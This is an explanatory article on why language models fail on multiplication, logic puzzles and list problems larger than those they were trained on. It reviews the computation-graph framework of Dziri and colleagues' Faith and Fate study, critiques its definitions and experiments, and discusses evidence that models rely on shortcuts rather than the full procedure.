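# Why language models fail when problems need deeper or wider computation than their training covered

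## Computation graphs, depth and width

Large language models can solve almost every arithmetic or logic problem of one size and then fail on almost every problem slightly larger. In the best-known demonstration, *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on worked multiplications of up to three digits by two. The model then solved new problems of those sizes nearly perfectly but failed entirely on larger ones. A person who has learned long multiplication is slower and makes more mistakes with bigger numbers, but can still use the same method. Newer models can handle larger problems before they fail, but they show the same pattern. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) found that most of eight current models were near-perfect on short logical proofs but close to chance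 once the proofs ran past ten steps. Researchers call this drop in accuracy a collapse. They draw each problem as a diagram of its steps to define what makes one problem larger than another.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), for instance, feeds 349 to its small models as three tokens, with further tokens for the plus and equals signs. The program running the network picks a next token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it reaches a token that marks the end. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers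 once for each new token. The stack has the same number of layers for every question.

This makes arithmetic awkward. People write 343 from left to right but work it out from right to left, because the leading digit depends on carries from the other digits. A model that answers at once has to write the leading 3 before any other digit.

A scratchpad, meaning intermediate steps written in a fixed format before the answer, eases the difficulty. For 35 × 90, Dziri and colleagues' scratchpad first multiplies 35 by 0 to get the partial product 0. It then calculates 5 × 9 = 45, writes 5 and carries 4, and calculates 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, which gives the partial product 315. Finally, it shifts 315 one place left and adds the partial products to get 3,150. Each line becomes part of the text that the network reads on its next pass, so later steps can use earlier results. A chain of thought serves the same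 purpose in free text. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well).

Developers first train a model on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. A test problem is in-distribution if it has the same kind and size as the training examples, even if it was not one of them. Dziri and colleagues held back a tenth of their multiplication problems from training to test models on such problems. Out-of-distribution problems lie outside the range of the training examples, here because they are larger in some respect. Length generalization is success on problems longer than any in training. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so they must partly guess which problems are in-distribution.

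### The graph of 7 × 49

Dziri and colleagues define a computation graph for one algorithm running on one input. Each value in the run is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the algorithm used the first value to compute the second. Each computed node is labeled with the operation that produced it, which comes from a fixed set of primitives. For long multiplication, the primitives are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, taking the carry, and joining digits together. The input nodes have no incoming arrows, and the answer is the only node with no outgoing arrows. No path of arrows returns to its starting node, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

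Take 7 × 49 as a schoolchild would do it. Seven nines are 63: write 3, carry 6. Seven fours are 28, and the carry makes 34. Put 34 in front of the 3 and the answer is 343. In its simplest drawing this has nine nodes:

| Value | Where it comes from | Longest path from an input | Shortest path from an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4 and 9 | the question | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 | 1 |
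| 3 | last digit of 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | carry from 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 343 | 34 followed by 3 | 4 | 3 |

Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the answer. Here that path runs 7, 63, 6, 34, 343, so the depth is 4. Adding people doesn't shorten the path if the method stays the same. A second person could work out 28 while the first works out 63, but nobody can write 34 until the carry is known. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, 9 / 4 = 2.25.

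Width is less clearly defined than depth. Dziri and colleagues want it to measure the largest number of values that the procedure must hold at the same time. Their formula takes each node's shortest distance from any input and returns the mode, the distance that occurs most often. In the table, the distances 0 and 2 occur three times each, so there is no single mode, and even a single mode would be a distance rather than a count of values. They presumably intend the number of nodes that share the most common distance, which is three. That number only approximates what they want to measure, because the procedure may have to hold an early value for a long time before using it, as it does with the final 3 here. "Width" is best read loosely, as roughly how many intermediate values the procedure holds at once. Average parallelism gives a definite number, and Dziri and colleagues plot GPT-4's accuracy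 on multiplication against it.

The paper's drawing of 7 × 49 has fourteen nodes. The extra values fit a procedure that treats 63 and 28 as separate partial products, splits each into digits, and adds by columns. The ones column gives 3. The tens column gives 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves 4 and carries 1. The hundreds column gives 2 + 1 = 3. On that reading, the longest path runs 7, 63, 6, 14, 1, 3, 343, so the depth is 6 for the same multiplication. Both drawings are valid, but they count different things as one step, so a figure for depth means little without a list of the primitives used.

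In the simpler drawing, lengthening 49 to 249 adds one more carry. The 34, which previously went straight into the answer, now splits into a 4 to write down and a 3 to carry. Adding the 3 to 7 × 2 = 14 makes 17, so the answer is 1,743. The extra digit adds five nodes and two steps of depth. In general, multiplying a single digit by an n-digit number (n ≥ 2) takes 5n − 1 nodes at depth 2n. Seven times a hundred-digit number has depth 200, but its average parallelism is still just under 2.5. Sorting problems by average parallelism alone would therefore barely separate this one from 7 × 49, even though it is harder.

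Lengthening the 7 instead adds a second row. In 27 × 49, the row for 7 still gives 343, and the new row gives 2 × 49 = 98. The second row doesn't depend on the first, so the two can be computed in parallel. A final shifted addition, 343 + 980, gives 1,323. If that addition counts as one step, the new digit adds eight nodes but only one step of depth. If the addition is worked out column by column, its carries add further depth. *Faith and fate*, Dziri's (2023) short summary of the paper, describes width more generally as the result of applying a function several times independently, and depth as the result of applying it repeatedly to its own output.

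### The graph belongs to the algorithm

Long multiplication is one way to multiply. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out another, which collects all the digit products that belong to the same column before it carries anything. If a₀, a₁ and so on are the digits of one factor, counting from the ones place, and b₀, b₁ and so on those of the other, then column k receives the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. The last digit of that total goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 27 × 49, the ones column holds 63, which leaves 3 and carries 6. The tens column holds 28 + 18 + 6 = 52, which leaves 2 and carries 5, and the hundreds column holds 8 + 5 = 13. The answer is 1,323 again, from a different graph:

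| Calculation | Nodes | Depth | Average parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 49, simplest drawing | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 7 × 49, partial products added by column | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 7 × 249, simplest drawing | 14 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 27 × 49, row by row | 17 | 5 | 3.40 |
| 27 × 49, column by column | 15 | 6 | 2.50 |

For other problems, the choice of algorithm matters far more. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven sequential steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes only three. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) extends the idea to any device that has a finite number of states and moves to a new state with each symbol it reads. Each symbol can be represented as a small table of which state leads to which, and two neighbouring tables can be combined into one. About ten rounds of pairwise combining therefore cover a thousand symbols,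 which would take a thousand steps if processed one at a time. A transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

Some problems don't seem to allow this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an easy Sudoku, where a solver can fill many blanks independently, with a hard one, where each blank depends on others. It calls the easy kind wide and the hard kind deep. Rule 110 is a clearer example. It is a row of on-or-off cells in which eight fixed rules determine each new row from the one before. As far as anyone knows, finding the state of a cell many rows down generally requires working through the rows in between. A solver can often trade depth for width, but may then need exponentially more parallel operations. Complexity theorists widely believe that no efficient shortcut exists for such problems,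 but they have not proved it. This belief concerns only the general case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow method may handle most of the instances that come up in practice.

When experimenters say a problem has depth 20, they are describing the procedure they had in mind, and a cleverer procedure may be shallower. They also count depth in different units, so ten steps in one study may not be as hard as ten in another. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measures depth by the number of equations for competition mathematics, by calculator steps for school word problems, and by levels of nesting for computer code. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, count the distinct stages of a logical proof, including the dead ends that the search runs into, because nobody knows the shortest route at the start. Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoid dead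 ends by giving each conclusion only one rule that could establish it.

A model also doesn't have to follow a computation graph that a person would draw. Bai and colleagues analyzed a small two-layer transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out its steps. Its first layer forms products of digit pairs and stores them at various positions in the text, and its second layer gathers the products needed for the current answer digit. These steps form a shallow computation graph that the model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned the highest digit of the answer first and worked downward, although carries travel upward from the ones digit. They did so even when the training examples listed the answer's digits in reverse. The order in which a model learns the digits need not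 be the order in which it computes them, but a model that gets the leading digit right while the lower digits are mostly wrong cannot be deriving it from correct results in the lower columns.

### Three ways of going beyond training

A problem can go beyond a model's training in three ways. It can need more steps in sequence (depth), as 7 × 249 does for a model trained on problems like 7 × 49. It can need more branches in parallel (width), as 27 × 49 does. Or its text can be longer, as when a question comes with fifty pages of facts and only one matters. Multiplication is poorly suited to separating these, because every added digit also lengthens the input, so some researchers build artificial tasks instead. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) has one task for depth, a chain of lookups in which each depends on the last. It has another for handling several dependencies at once, much like the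 question "Who are Alice's nephews?", which requires following every sibling's branch of a family tree.

That work uses "breadth" for handling several dependencies, which is close to width as defined above, but other papers use the word differently. Tong and colleagues use it for the number of different problems of a given size, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses it for carrying the same reasoning over to new wording and settings. A model can do well on breadth in either of these last two senses without encountering a wider graph.

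Separating the effects of depth and length takes deliberate experimental design, as the proof experiments of Al-Negheimish and colleagues show. Each of their problems gives the model a program, made up of facts and rules such as "p holds if q and s hold", and asks whether a given statement follows. At first, every proof needed all the rules in the text, so depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, and a statistical analysis attributed nearly all the errors to length. They then wrote fifty new programs and asked questions of different depths about each, so that length stayed the same across depths, at a median of 2,604 tokens. Averaged over four models, accuracy fell from 85.5% on questions that needed only a single fact to 68.3% on questions at depth 10, where guessing would score 50%. Length also reduced accuracy, since the score on single-fact questions had been 99.1% with much shorter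 programs of 133 tokens.

That experiment separates depth from length but not from width. In the original problems, the text roughly doubled with every two levels of depth, from 690 tokens at depth 6 to 1,328 at depth 8 and 2,543 at depth 10, because most rules have more than one condition and each condition needs its own proof. A deeper question about the same program therefore has more branches to check, and these extra branches may cause some of the loss that the authors attribute to depth.

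Whether greater depth or greater width lowers accuracy also depends on the question. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave eight models descriptions of real scientific papers and their references, and varied the length of the citation path separately from the number of papers connected to the starting one. When the models were asked whether a chain of citations links two papers, longer chains lowered accuracy. When they were asked how many papers a given one connects to, there was no single chain to follow. Half of the models never gave a correct count, and the others did worse as the number of connected papers grew.

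## GPT models on multiplication, logic grids and dynamic programming

Dziri and colleagues ran their experiments between January and May 2023 on what are now older models. They picked three tasks with known algorithms: multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum. For each task, a short program could generate problems of any size, solve them and draw their computation graphs.

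Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and two smaller open models, Google's FlanT5 and Meta's LLaMA. Zero-shot prompts contained only the question, while few-shot prompts began with a few solved examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on large sets of examples, either with answers alone or with scratchpads. They gave each model 500 test problems per task.

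### The rules and a worked example of each task

The multiplication problems had factors of one to five digits, and the computation graphs followed long multiplication row by row. There are 81 problems with two nonzero one-digit factors and 8.1 billion with two five-digit factors.

The best-known logic grid puzzle appeared in *Life International* on December 17, 1962, under the headline "Who Owns the Zebra?", according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. It has fifteen sentences about five houses, whose residents differ in nationality, pet and other attributes. Many people credit the puzzle to Einstein, probably wrongly.

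Dziri and colleagues generated their own puzzles, with two to six houses and two to six attributes. Their program filled in a random solution, wrote down every clue that was true of it, and then deleted redundant clues at random until it had a set with only one solution. One of their examples has three houses in a row. The residents are Peter, Eric and Arnold, their favorite sports are soccer, tennis and basketball, and their cars are a Tesla, a Ford and a Camry. There are six clues:

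1. The Ford owner loves tennis.
2. Arnold lives in the third house.
3. The Camry owner lives directly to the left of the Ford owner.
4. Eric owns the Camry.
5. Eric loves basketball.
6. The tennis lover and the soccer lover live next to each other.

The algorithm behind the graph is greedy. It looks for a single clue that fills at least one cell of the table, and tries pairs of clues only if no single clue will do, then threes, and so on. Here clue 2 immediately puts Arnold in house 3. No other clue fills a cell by itself, so the algorithm turns to pairs. Clue 6 means that basketball can't be in the middle house, because tennis and soccer would then be at opposite ends. Clue 5 gives basketball to Eric, and Arnold already has house 3, so Eric must be in house 1. The rest follows one clue at a time:

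| Step | Clues used | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Arnold in house 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | Eric and basketball in house 1, Peter in house 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Camry in house 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Ford in house 2, Tesla in house 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Tennis in house 2, soccer in house 3 |

In the computation graph, the clues are the inputs and each partly filled table is a node computed from the table before it. This puzzle therefore has depth 5. Another puzzle with three houses and three attributes may need more or fewer steps, depending on its clues.

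The chance of guessing the solution at random falls quickly as the puzzles grow. Two houses with two attributes allow only 4 possible tables, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. Three houses with three attributes, the size in the example, allow 216 tables, four with four allow 331,776, and five with five allow about 25 billion.

The third task gives the solver a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5. The solver must pick the numbers with the largest sum without picking two neighbors, then write 1 for each number picked and 2 for each number left out. If several choices tie, the correct answer is the one whose 1s and 2s come first in dictionary order, which favors picking earlier numbers. Always taking the largest number available can give the wrong answer. In the list [4, 5, 4], it would take the 5 and rule out both fours, which add up to 8.

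In the general form of this problem, any two items may conflict, and nobody knows a fast method for every case. When only neighbors conflict, dynamic programming solves it quickly. Dynamic programming means solving smaller versions of a problem first and reusing their answers. Let aᵢ be the number at position i, and let dpᵢ be the largest sum available from position i to the end of the list. At each position there are two options. Skipping the number leaves dpᵢ₊₁. Taking it rules out the next number, which leaves aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂. The sum can't be worse than 0, because it is always possible to pick nothing. So:

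dpᵢ = max(dpᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dpᵢ₊₂, 0)

The algorithm works backward from the end of the list, where there is nothing further to add. For [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] it gives:

| Position | Number | If skipped | If taken | dp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |

The best possible sum is 8. A second pass, from the front, finds the numbers that produce it. At position 1, the best sum comes from taking the 3, so the answer begins with 1. That rules out position 2, which gets a 2. At position 3, taking the number would give a sum of only 3, while skipping it gives 5, so it also gets a 2. At position 4, the best sum comes from taking the 5, which rules out position 5. The answer is [1, 2, 2, 1, 2].

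A longer list lengthens both passes, which makes the graph deeper. Dziri and colleagues chose a version of the algorithm whose graph has the same shape for every list of a given length. This makes the task easy to analyze, but it means depth, width and length can't vary separately.

### What the models could do without further training

Accuracy on multiplication fell from nearly 100% to 0% by the time the numbers had five digits. The table gives zero-shot scores for GPT-3 and ChatGPT and few-shot scores for GPT-4, ordered by the number of one-digit products that long multiplication needs.

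| Digits in the two factors | One-digit products | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 (few-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 76% | 98% | 95% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 41% | 85% | 88% |
| 4 and 2 | 8 | 28% | 51% | 76% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 9% | 55% | 56% |
| 5 and 2 | 10 | 10% | 26% | 42% |
| 4 and 3 | 12 | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 5 and 3 | 15 | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
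| 5 and 5 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's score drops at every row, and the scores in the other two columns also fall, except for one small rise in each. Text length can't fully explain the drop. GPT-4 solved 95% of problems multiplying a 5-digit number by a 1-digit number, 76% of 4-digit by 2-digit problems and 56% of 3-digit by 3-digit problems, although all three types have six digits in the question and five or six in the answer.

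Depth doesn't explain the difference either, at least if the final addition of the rows counts as one step. Under that assumption, the graph for multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit has 24 nodes and a depth of 10. The graph for multiplying two three-digit numbers has 37 nodes and a depth of only 7, yet the models did worse on that problem. Counting each column of the final addition as a separate step would deepen the second graph and make the comparison less clear. Whichever way the addition is counted, the models did worse when there were more rows to compute and combine.

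Solved examples barely helped. With a few-shot prompt that also described long multiplication in words, ChatGPT's accuracy at multiplying two three-digit numbers rose from 55% to 58%, and GPT-4's fell from 59% to 56%. Dziri and colleagues report that examples with scratchpads raised GPT-4's accuracy on the same problems from 59% to 92%, although its accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero.

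The open models were weaker from the start. On two two-digit numbers, LLaMA scored 42% and FlanT5 5%.

As problems grew, the models failed sooner on the logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes, but only 10% of those with four of each and none with five of each, according to Quanta Magazine. ChatGPT solved 80% of the smallest puzzles and GPT-3 solved 60%, while random guessing would score 25%. Neither solved any puzzles the size of the one with Eric, Peter and Arnold.

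The puzzle scores are noisier than those for multiplication. Along one edge of the grid of sizes, ChatGPT's accuracy goes from 80% to 40%, 10%, 40% and 0%. The second 40% is probably due to a small sample, since 500 puzzles spread evenly over 25 sizes would leave only 20 for each. The overall fall is too large to be explained by sample size, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Solved examples did not help at all on the puzzles.

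Accuracy on the list problem also fell as the lists grew from two numbers to ten. FlanT5 and LLaMA scored near zero at every length.

These results show how large a problem each model could handle, but not why it failed on larger ones. Perhaps the models' original training included many small problems but very few large ones, and they would have solved the large ones with more training on them. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to test this explanation.

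### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

For multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used every problem in which each factor had at most four digits and the product of the digit counts was at most nine. The largest problems were therefore three digits by three and four digits by two. They held back a tenth of the 1,799,091 problems for validation and another tenth for testing. For the list problem, they used every list of up to five numbers and tested the model on lists of six to ten. There are too many possible logic puzzles to include them all, so they generated a sample with up to four houses and four attributes.

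The paper's main text lists training sets of about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles, but its appendix swaps the last two figures. The main text must be right, because there are 11 + 121 + 1,331 + 14,641 + 161,051 = 177,155 possible lists of one to five numbers, and 80% of that is about 142,000. The figure of 1.8 million multiplications seems to be the full count before the split.

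Within these sizes, the fine-tuned model was almost perfect on problems it had not seen, including multiplying two three-digit numbers, where GPT-3 had scored 9% before fine-tuning. On the next size up, a four-digit number times a three-digit one, the fine-tuned model scored 2%, Quanta Magazine reports. GPT-3 had scored 4% on that size before fine-tuning, so training on well over a million smaller examples had not helped. On the other two tasks, accuracy was also high at the trained sizes and fell sharply beyond them.

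The fine-tuning test is much more informative than the prompted tests because the researchers knew exactly which problems GPT-3 had been trained on, so a lack of training at those sizes can't explain its failure. If GPT-3 had learned a general method from its examples, a few more digits should have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but not to nearly zero. Dziri drew the same conclusion, telling Quanta Magazine that a model that truly reasoned about the task "should get the implicit algorithm".

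The high scores at the trained sizes are less impressive than they look. The training set contained about four-fifths of all problems at those sizes, so every test problem closely resembled many training problems. The 810,000 problems with two three-digit factors include both 123 × 456 and 456 × 123, and the paper mentions no step to keep such pairs together when splitting the data. A model could therefore get many test problems right by recognizing a training problem with its factors swapped. This can't explain the scores on four-by-two-digit problems, which are counted in only one order, but each of those test problems would still differ from many training problems by a single digit.

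Problem sizes outside the fine-tuning range also weren't necessarily new to GPT-3, since they may have appeared in its original training data. Before fine-tuning, it already solved 85% of problems that multiplied a four-digit number by a one-digit number, so its original training must have covered some multiplication.

Dziri and colleagues also split the problems by the depth and width of their graphs instead of by size, training on the shallower or narrower ones and testing on the rest. GPT-3 again did well inside the training range and badly outside it. These results add limited new evidence, because the length of the list fixes the whole graph in the list problem, and the digit counts fix it in long multiplication. Splitting those problems by depth or width therefore just groups them by size again. Deeper graphs in these tests nearly always came with longer text, and often with greater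 width. Depth can vary at a fixed size only in the logic puzzles.

### Fine-tuning with every step written out

Answers alone give a model little help in finding the procedure, so Dziri and colleagues repeated the experiment with scratchpads that spelled it out. This lengthened a multiplication example from about 20 tokens to about 250 and made training much more expensive, so they lowered the limit to three-digit by two-digit problems. Their counts for each problem size add up to 98,091 problems within that limit.

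In the paper's grid of scores, accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% at the trained sizes and was far lower at every larger size, as Alexis Gallagher (2024) of the research lab Answer.AI points out in *Faith and Fate: Transformers as fuzzy pattern matchers*. Dziri and colleagues say the models failed completely on wider and deeper graphs in all three tasks.

Scratchpad training made GPT-3 worse at some problems. Before fine-tuning, it solved 85% of problems that multiplied a four-digit number by a single digit. Afterward, its answers had the right number of digits only 12% of the time, so it can't have solved more than 12% of them. The training had apparently taught it a routine for shorter numbers, which it applied even where its earlier approach would have worked better. Similarly, when GPT-3 answered the list problem without a scratchpad, it often returned a list of the wrong length.

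The format of the scratchpad may partly explain the failures. The sample for 35 × 90 identifies each digit by its place, as in "the digit in the tens place", and labels the two partial products A and B. Training on factors of up to three digits by two never requires the phrase "thousands place" or a third label. Larger problems presumably would require both, so the model would have to extend the format's vocabulary as well as the calculation. The sample also adds the partial products in a single line, without working through the columns, so this step grows with the problem. For two four-digit numbers, that line would have to add four numbers of up to eight digits at once.

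The sample scratchpad for the list problem prints a false inequality where the rule against neighbors excludes a number. For position 2 of [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] it has "7 != 2 + 5", where "!=" means "is not equal to", and for position 5 it has "2 != 2". The template joins each inequality with "or" to a correct statement that the number is unavailable, so the line as a whole is still true. GPT-3 reached near-perfect accuracy on short lists with this format, so the false inequalities did not stop it from learning, but they may have made the general rule harder to identify.

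Dziri and colleagues tried both wordy and brief versions of the multiplication scratchpad and reported the one that worked best. They acknowledge that other formats might give different results, but conclude that generating one token at a time poses a fundamental challenge for transformers that step-by-step solutions can't remove. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it comes from fine-tuning one model, through OpenAI's commercial service, with essentially one format per task. It does show that a model can imitate a correct written procedure almost flawlessly on problems of familiar sizes and still fail to extend it to larger ones.

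Random sampling may also have lowered accuracy somewhat. Dziri and colleagues drew each token at random from the most probable candidates that together made up 70% of the probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. When a single token has at least 70% of the probability, the two methods give the same result. Otherwise, sampling can pick a wrong token even when the most likely one is right, and a long scratchpad gives this many chances to happen. The near-perfect scores at trained sizes suggest that such errors were rare there, but they could have been more common on larger problems.

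### Longer training and one token per digit

Dziri and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 might have needed more training. Researchers had found that some small networks start to solve new problems long after they have learned their training examples, which is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for it in multiplication, the only task for which they could afford the test. They trained GPT-3 on questions and answers for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data instead of the 14 in the main experiment, at a cost of $50,000. Training with scratchpads for 30,000 steps, or 40 passes instead of 16, cost another $40,000.

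Accuracy at the trained sizes stopped rising long before training ended, and accuracy on larger problems never improved, so the main result probably didn't come from stopping slightly too early. Much longer training could still change the result, though Dziri and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of multiplication may delay or prevent such a change. They add that a method needing that much training would be impractical.

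They also could not avoid the problem by training on every size of interest. There are about 9.1 billion multiplications with factors of up to five digits. They estimated that training on all of them for four passes would cost around $12 million if the examples contained only answers, and far more if they included scratchpads. The training data would still not cover six-digit factors.

Another possible cause was the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. When one token holds several digits, the input isn't separated into the columns that long multiplication depends on. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI design, from scratch with one token for each digit and each mathematical symbol. Its training set had about 90 million problems, with factors of up to four digits. The model still failed to multiply two three-digit numbers.

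That result is weaker evidence about tokens than it first appears. GPT2-XL had not learned to multiply two three-digit numbers, which were well inside its training range, so its performance on larger numbers could not show whether it generalized. The mix of examples may have contributed, since 81 million of the problems had two four-digit factors and fewer than 1% had two three-digit ones. The test shows that separate tokens for digits aren't enough to make multiplication learnable, but they might still have helped GPT-3, which had mastered its own training sizes, multiply larger numbers.

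Later work found the same problem. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with two to twelve layers all scored below 1% on products of two four-digit numbers after standard training. Bai and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that did learn such products, but with a different training method. GPT-3 learned three-digit products with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it was far larger or had already learned some arithmetic.

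## How models reach right answers without the full computation

GPT-3 solved small problems but failed on slightly larger ones. Dziri and colleagues propose that it solved the small ones by subgraph matching, which means reusing fragments of computation from training instead of running the general procedure. For example, the computation graph of 7 × 249 contains most of the graph of 7 × 49, so a model trained on the smaller problem could reuse that part and have little left to compute. As problems grow, familiar fragments cover less of the graph, and the model has to combine them in ways that did not appear in its training.

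The evidence that models can reach right answers without the full computation comes from which digits are correct when a model's answer is wrong, how often fragments of the test problems appeared in training, and whether the steps written before a right answer were also right.

### Digits that are easy to predict

Some digits of a product are predictable without multiplying the whole numbers. Dziri and colleagues measure this with relative information gain. Let Y be a digit of the answer and X one or more digits of the question. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The gain is the share of the uncertainty that X removes:

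(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

It is 0 if X is no help at all and 1 if X settles Y completely.

The last digits of two factors determine the last digit of their product. Write the factors as 10p + a and 10q + b, where a and b are the last digits. The product is 10(10pq + pb + qa) + ab, and the part multiplied by 10 can't affect the last digit. For 27 × 49, the last digit comes from 7 × 9 = 63, so the product ends in 3. The gain is therefore 1.000, however long the factors are.

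Knowing the last digit of only one factor helps much less in predicting the product's last digit than knowing both. If one factor ends in 0, so does the product, and if it ends in 5, the product ends in 0 or 5. But if it ends in 7, the product can end in any digit. The uncertainty about the product's last digit is 3.03 bits before seeing either factor and averages 2.36 bits after seeing one factor's last digit, a reduction of about 22%.

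The first digits give a good estimate but not a certain answer. Two-digit factors that start with 2 and 4 have a product between 20 × 40 = 800 and 29 × 49 = 1,421. Dziri and colleagues add a leading zero to shorter products, so the first digit here is either 0 or 1. For two three-digit factors, they calculate these gains:

| Digit of the product | Known digits of the factors | Relative information gain |
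|---|---|---|
| First | One first digit | 0.199 |
| First | Both first digits | 0.792 |
| Second | Both first digits | 0.088 |
| Second to last | Both last digits | 0.101 |
| Last | One last digit | 0.223 |
| Last | Both last digits | 1.000 |

If models learn whatever can be predicted from a few input digits, they should do well on the first and last digits of a product and badly on the middle ones. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole product. They also predicted the product's length and number of trailing zeros well. The list problem showed a similar pattern. Knowing only the first number removes 69% of the uncertainty about whether to pick it, compared with about half for numbers in the middle. GPT-3 was most accurate on the first number, which was also among the numbers GPT-4 handled most accurately.

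*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to multiply three- to five-digit numbers. Both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing.

Chance-level accuracy on the middle digits of a product is better evidence of a shortcut than high accuracy on the first and last digits. A careless person doing long multiplication would also do best on the first and last digits, because the last digit takes only one step and most slips are too small to change the first. But that person would still get many of the middle digits right.

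Information gain shows which shortcuts exist, but not which ones a model uses. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that models answering without a chain of thought often got the first digit right and the last digit wrong, even though the last digit has the higher gain. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of only 0.13. This rose to 0.43 when the researchers supplied all the correct earlier digits of the answer, although the question already determines those digits. Apparently the model either had not learned to get the last digit from a single entry in the multiplication table, or could not do so reliably at the end of a long number.

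### How often the fragments appeared in training

Dziri and colleagues define a node's full computation as the node together with everything that leads to it. In the simplest graph of 7 × 49, the full computation of the carried 6 contains 7, 9, 63 and 6. The full computation of 34 also contains 4, 28 and 34 itself. Training on 7 × 89 would therefore show a model the full computation of the 6, but not of the 34.

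The researchers counted how often the full computation leading to each node in the model's solutions appeared in the graphs of the training problems. They averaged these counts at each depth, separately for right and wrong answers. In both multiplication and the list problem, the computations behind right answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. At large depths both averages approached zero, because the deepest computations make up nearly the whole problem and no test problem was in the training data.

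This result is weaker than it looks, because the definition uses the graph the model wrote, including its mistakes. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 62, neither that step nor anything computed from it can match a correctly worked training example. Wrong answers would therefore contain rarer fragments whatever caused the mistakes. Counting the fragments in each problem's correct graph would avoid this.

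Even then, frequency and success could have a common cause. Shallow fragments appear in more training problems than deep ones, and they are also easier because they take fewer steps. Comparing fragments of the same depth controls for depth, but these fragments can still differ in number of digits, and those with fewer digits are both more common and easier.

A controlled experiment would keep the test problems the same and change only how often their fragments appear in training. One model could be trained on many longer problems that contain 7 × 49 and very few that contain 8 × 37, and another model on the reverse. If frequency itself affects accuracy, each model should do better on new problems that contain the fragment that was common in its training.

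Changing the number base is another way to separate familiarity from difficulty. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The carrying procedure is the same as in base 10, but texts contain far fewer examples of base-9 addition. The researchers included bases 9 and 11 because they are rarer than bases 8 and 16.

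In a small experiment with a sliding puzzle, the easiest problems were also the rarest. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Aatish Bhatia, 2026) describes a small GPT trained from scratch on a million solutions to random boards of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorized their solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

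But the model failed on a board one move from completion. Given a board already solved, it moved tiles instead of stopping, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so training had included almost no easy starting positions. If success depended only on how easy a board was, the model should have done best on these easy boards.

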